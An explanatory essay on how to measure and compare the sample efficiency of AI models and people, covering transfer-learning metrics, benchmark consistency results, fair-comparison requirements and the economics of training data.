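Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, reviewed measures of how much earlier training helps a program with a new task. They recommend using several, because each has a flaw. The final score doesn't show how many examples the program needed, the starting score doesn't measure learning on the new task, and the number of examples needed to reach a target score depends on an arbitrary target. The total area under the learning curve can favour a slow learner that ends up slightly better. If A rose to 92% after its 10,000th example and B stayed at 90%, A would overtake B on total area after about 20,000 more examples.

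Taylor and Stone also ask whether to include a system's earlier training when counting the examples it needs. If A had studied 100,000 related questions beforehand, it would need 101,000 examples in total to reach 80%, compared with B's 100. Earlier training matters to someone deciding which system to build, but not to someone choosing between two finished ones. Most of the research they reviewed didn't count it.

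*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* proposes a measure that needs no target. The learner meets examples one at a time and gives a probability to each possible answer before it sees the right one. Each example adds −log₂ *p* bits to its score, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer, so a lower score is better. Guessing evenly among four answers adds 2 bits, while giving the right answer a 90% probability adds 0.15. Over 100 questions, a learner that guesses for the first ten and then gives the right answer 90% each time scores about 34 bits. One that never learns scores 200. One that knew the rule from the start scores 15, so this measure doesn't separate what a learner already knew from what it learned either.

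Researchers sometimes set the target relative to each learner's own best performance. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes two ways to decide when a model has learned a task during training: when its accuracy first passes a fixed level, or when it first reaches a set fraction of its best accuracy. The second method is reasonable for finding the order in which one model learns different tasks, but risky for comparing learners. A system that never gets past 50% would reach nine-tenths of its best at 45%, and could look very fast.

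### Whether knowledge can stand in for learning ability

Language models have a far larger head start than system A. Some people who debate AI online argue that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a huge amount of knowledge can make up for modest intelligence. In their view, models have stored so many facts and problem-solving procedures that they can compete with people in many fields while learning much less from each example. They would measure intelligence by the number of examples or bits a system needs to learn a concept. If the count includes all of a model's training, people still need far fewer.

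Critics doubt that anyone can split performance in this way. Intelligence may consist largely of knowing how to solve problems, in which case a system that learns enough procedures does become more intelligent. People also depend on knowledge they get from others. Human infants differ from chimpanzees more in how readily they copy others than in how well they solve problems alone. Training in one field rarely helps people much in a distant one, and some Nobel prizewinners have held foolish opinions outside their own subjects.

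Games are a harder case for the critics, because a person who plays 1,000 games of chess or Go improves much more than a program that learns from as many. The critics reply that developers have had little reason to make programs learn from fewer games, because a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. Game-playing networks are also perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, so they need more data.

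The critics are right that knowledge and learning speed are hard to separate, because a good prior is a kind of knowledge. But researchers can still test the argument for separating them, because it implies that a model should learn slowly wherever its stored procedures don't apply. The ARC games count against this when a model learns from its input, while the experiment with the made-up chess ranking supports it when a model learns through changes to its weights.

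A better test would use tasks in which familiar habits lead to mistakes, such as a version of chess in which it is bad to control the centre. People would have to play it too, because they also find it hard to drop a habit. Another test would be to remove a principle from a model and count how many examples the model needs to work the principle out again.

### What a fair comparison has to state

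A learner can know more than it shows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics and child psychology to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so poor control of their hands probably explains the dropping.

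Firestone gives three ways to make comparisons fairer, each with an experiment that changed how researchers saw a difference between people and machines:

| Method | What researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Give machines human limits | Made image changes designed to fool networks that saw through a model of the human retina | The changes also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly |
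| Give people machine limits | Asked people to label meaningless-looking patterns using only labels available to the network | People agreed with the network more often than chance |
| Fit the task to each learner | Let networks have their own smallest recognisable pieces of a picture, not the pieces chosen for people | Networks' accuracy then dropped suddenly below a certain size, as people's does |

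Some differences between people and machines remain after such adjustments, but even these may come from training. When nine networks judged whether two shapes were the same, they scored at or barely above chance, which Firestone takes as a sign of a deep difference. Networks pretrained on other images have since generalised better on such problems.

A fair comparison of learners has to state four things. The first is which data it counts: total data, new-skill data or in-context examples. It should count that data for every learner and every stage of learning. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) examines whether each round of a system's training made later learning more efficient. Scores rose on new tasks of the kind the system trained on, but the records covered only some of the resources each round used. The paper therefore rightly concludes that it has not established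 any gain in efficiency.

Researchers comparing people and machines should also report what each side knew beforehand. They can't list everything, but they can report whether the people had met similar tasks and test both sides before the first example. The choice of task can decide the result. Taylor and Stone warn that earlier practice will hardly help people who are already good at a task, and that a program that gains a lot from practice may look impressive even if it performs terribly.

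Thirdly, it should say whether the training data included test items or close copies of them. If a model has seen the answers, the test measures memory rather than learning. Keeping the items private helps less when developers can train on close imitations, as with the ARC puzzles.

Finally, it should state what tools, time and computation each side had. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two memory settings. Thinking time can matter as much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared models at low and high reasoning settings. The higher setting raised a measure of consistency for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematics and similar tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

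### When an average hides inconsistency

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it reports only average accuracy. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variations that need the same skill. A system that has learned a general way to count objects should answer all four questions in a counting family correctly.

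The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. From the results they calculated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

Some of that drop follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other models.

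| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did better than the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on all four tries and 97.9% on at least one. It is therefore very consistent on each question, and most of its errors come from a dozen or so questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

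These blind spots are often narrow. When each of the 12 best models made errors in a family of four questions, it usually made them on only one question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. Models answered that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in 11 of 324. Perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, so many of the failures may come more from how models perceive pictures than from how they reason.

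The test doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. Four people tried each original question once, without a calculator or other tools. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four solved, yet people were right on those questions 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' scores. Most of the human mistakes were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. Nobody asked people to answer each question four times, so we don't know how they would do on the stricter measure.

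Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a small group of earlier models had answered wrongly at least once. The test is therefore suited to finding weak spots and gives a poor estimate of how often models fail on everyday questions. It is better for ranking models, and it shows how a small difference in average accuracy can matter. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Consistency matters more than average accuracy in an automated process with many steps, because one failure can spoil all the later steps.

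### When sample efficiency matters in practice

A company that sells an AI system may not care how many examples the system needed in training. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" because they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, because that person could then work on only one project at a time, while a model can work on millions.

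If a model needs 100,000 worked examples to learn a skill and experts charge $50 for each, the examples cost $5 million, or half a cent per use over a billion uses. A learner that needed only 100 examples would save only about half a cent per use. Many office tasks are common enough to keep the cost per use this low, and AI companies' revenue suggests that customers value models trained on them.

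In a reply on Dwarkesh Patel's site, a commenter whom Patel addresses as Nathan compares worrying about sample efficiency to the bad career strategy of fixing weaknesses instead of building on strengths. Another commenter suggests that heavy pretraining may itself make a model more sample-efficient, because a model whose loss falls far enough might need far fewer examples to learn each later skill. If so, the total data used also helps the model with rare tasks. Astra's results on the ARC games are consistent with this, though they can't show that pretraining was the cause.

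The argument for spreading costs fails when a skill has few uses. If only 1,000 people will ever need the skill, the $5 million comes to $5,000 per use, while a learner that needs 100 examples costs $5 per use. Some tasks also change before a slow learner has enough examples. Suppose a firm handles 200 cases a month of a kind not seen outside the firm. Within two weeks, system B would have the 100 examples it needs to reach 80%, while system A would need five months. If the rules changed every quarter, A would never reach 80%. A would still be the better choice for the first few dozen cases, as long as its general knowledge applied to them. Fast learning therefore matters most for tasks that supply a moderate number of examples. When a task comes up only a few times, the system that starts with more knowledge has the advantage.

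Patel thinks that many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote the essay.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency wouldn't solve this problem either, because the data for most valuable tasks doesn't exist. Training text contains plenty of advice about running a company or winning a negotiation, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing these things. Code is an exception, because the written code is the work itself. Reed expects models to get the missing data only by working in the real economy, since no simulation can supply preferences that customers have not yet revealed.

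This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could build an expert at everything inside a data centre. It is a weaker objection to sample efficiency, because a system working in the real economy receives examples a few at a time, and a learner that needs few of them will improve sooner. Reed replies that developers couldn't build such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The ARC games suggest that developers can make some progress with invented problems, at least for closed tasks.
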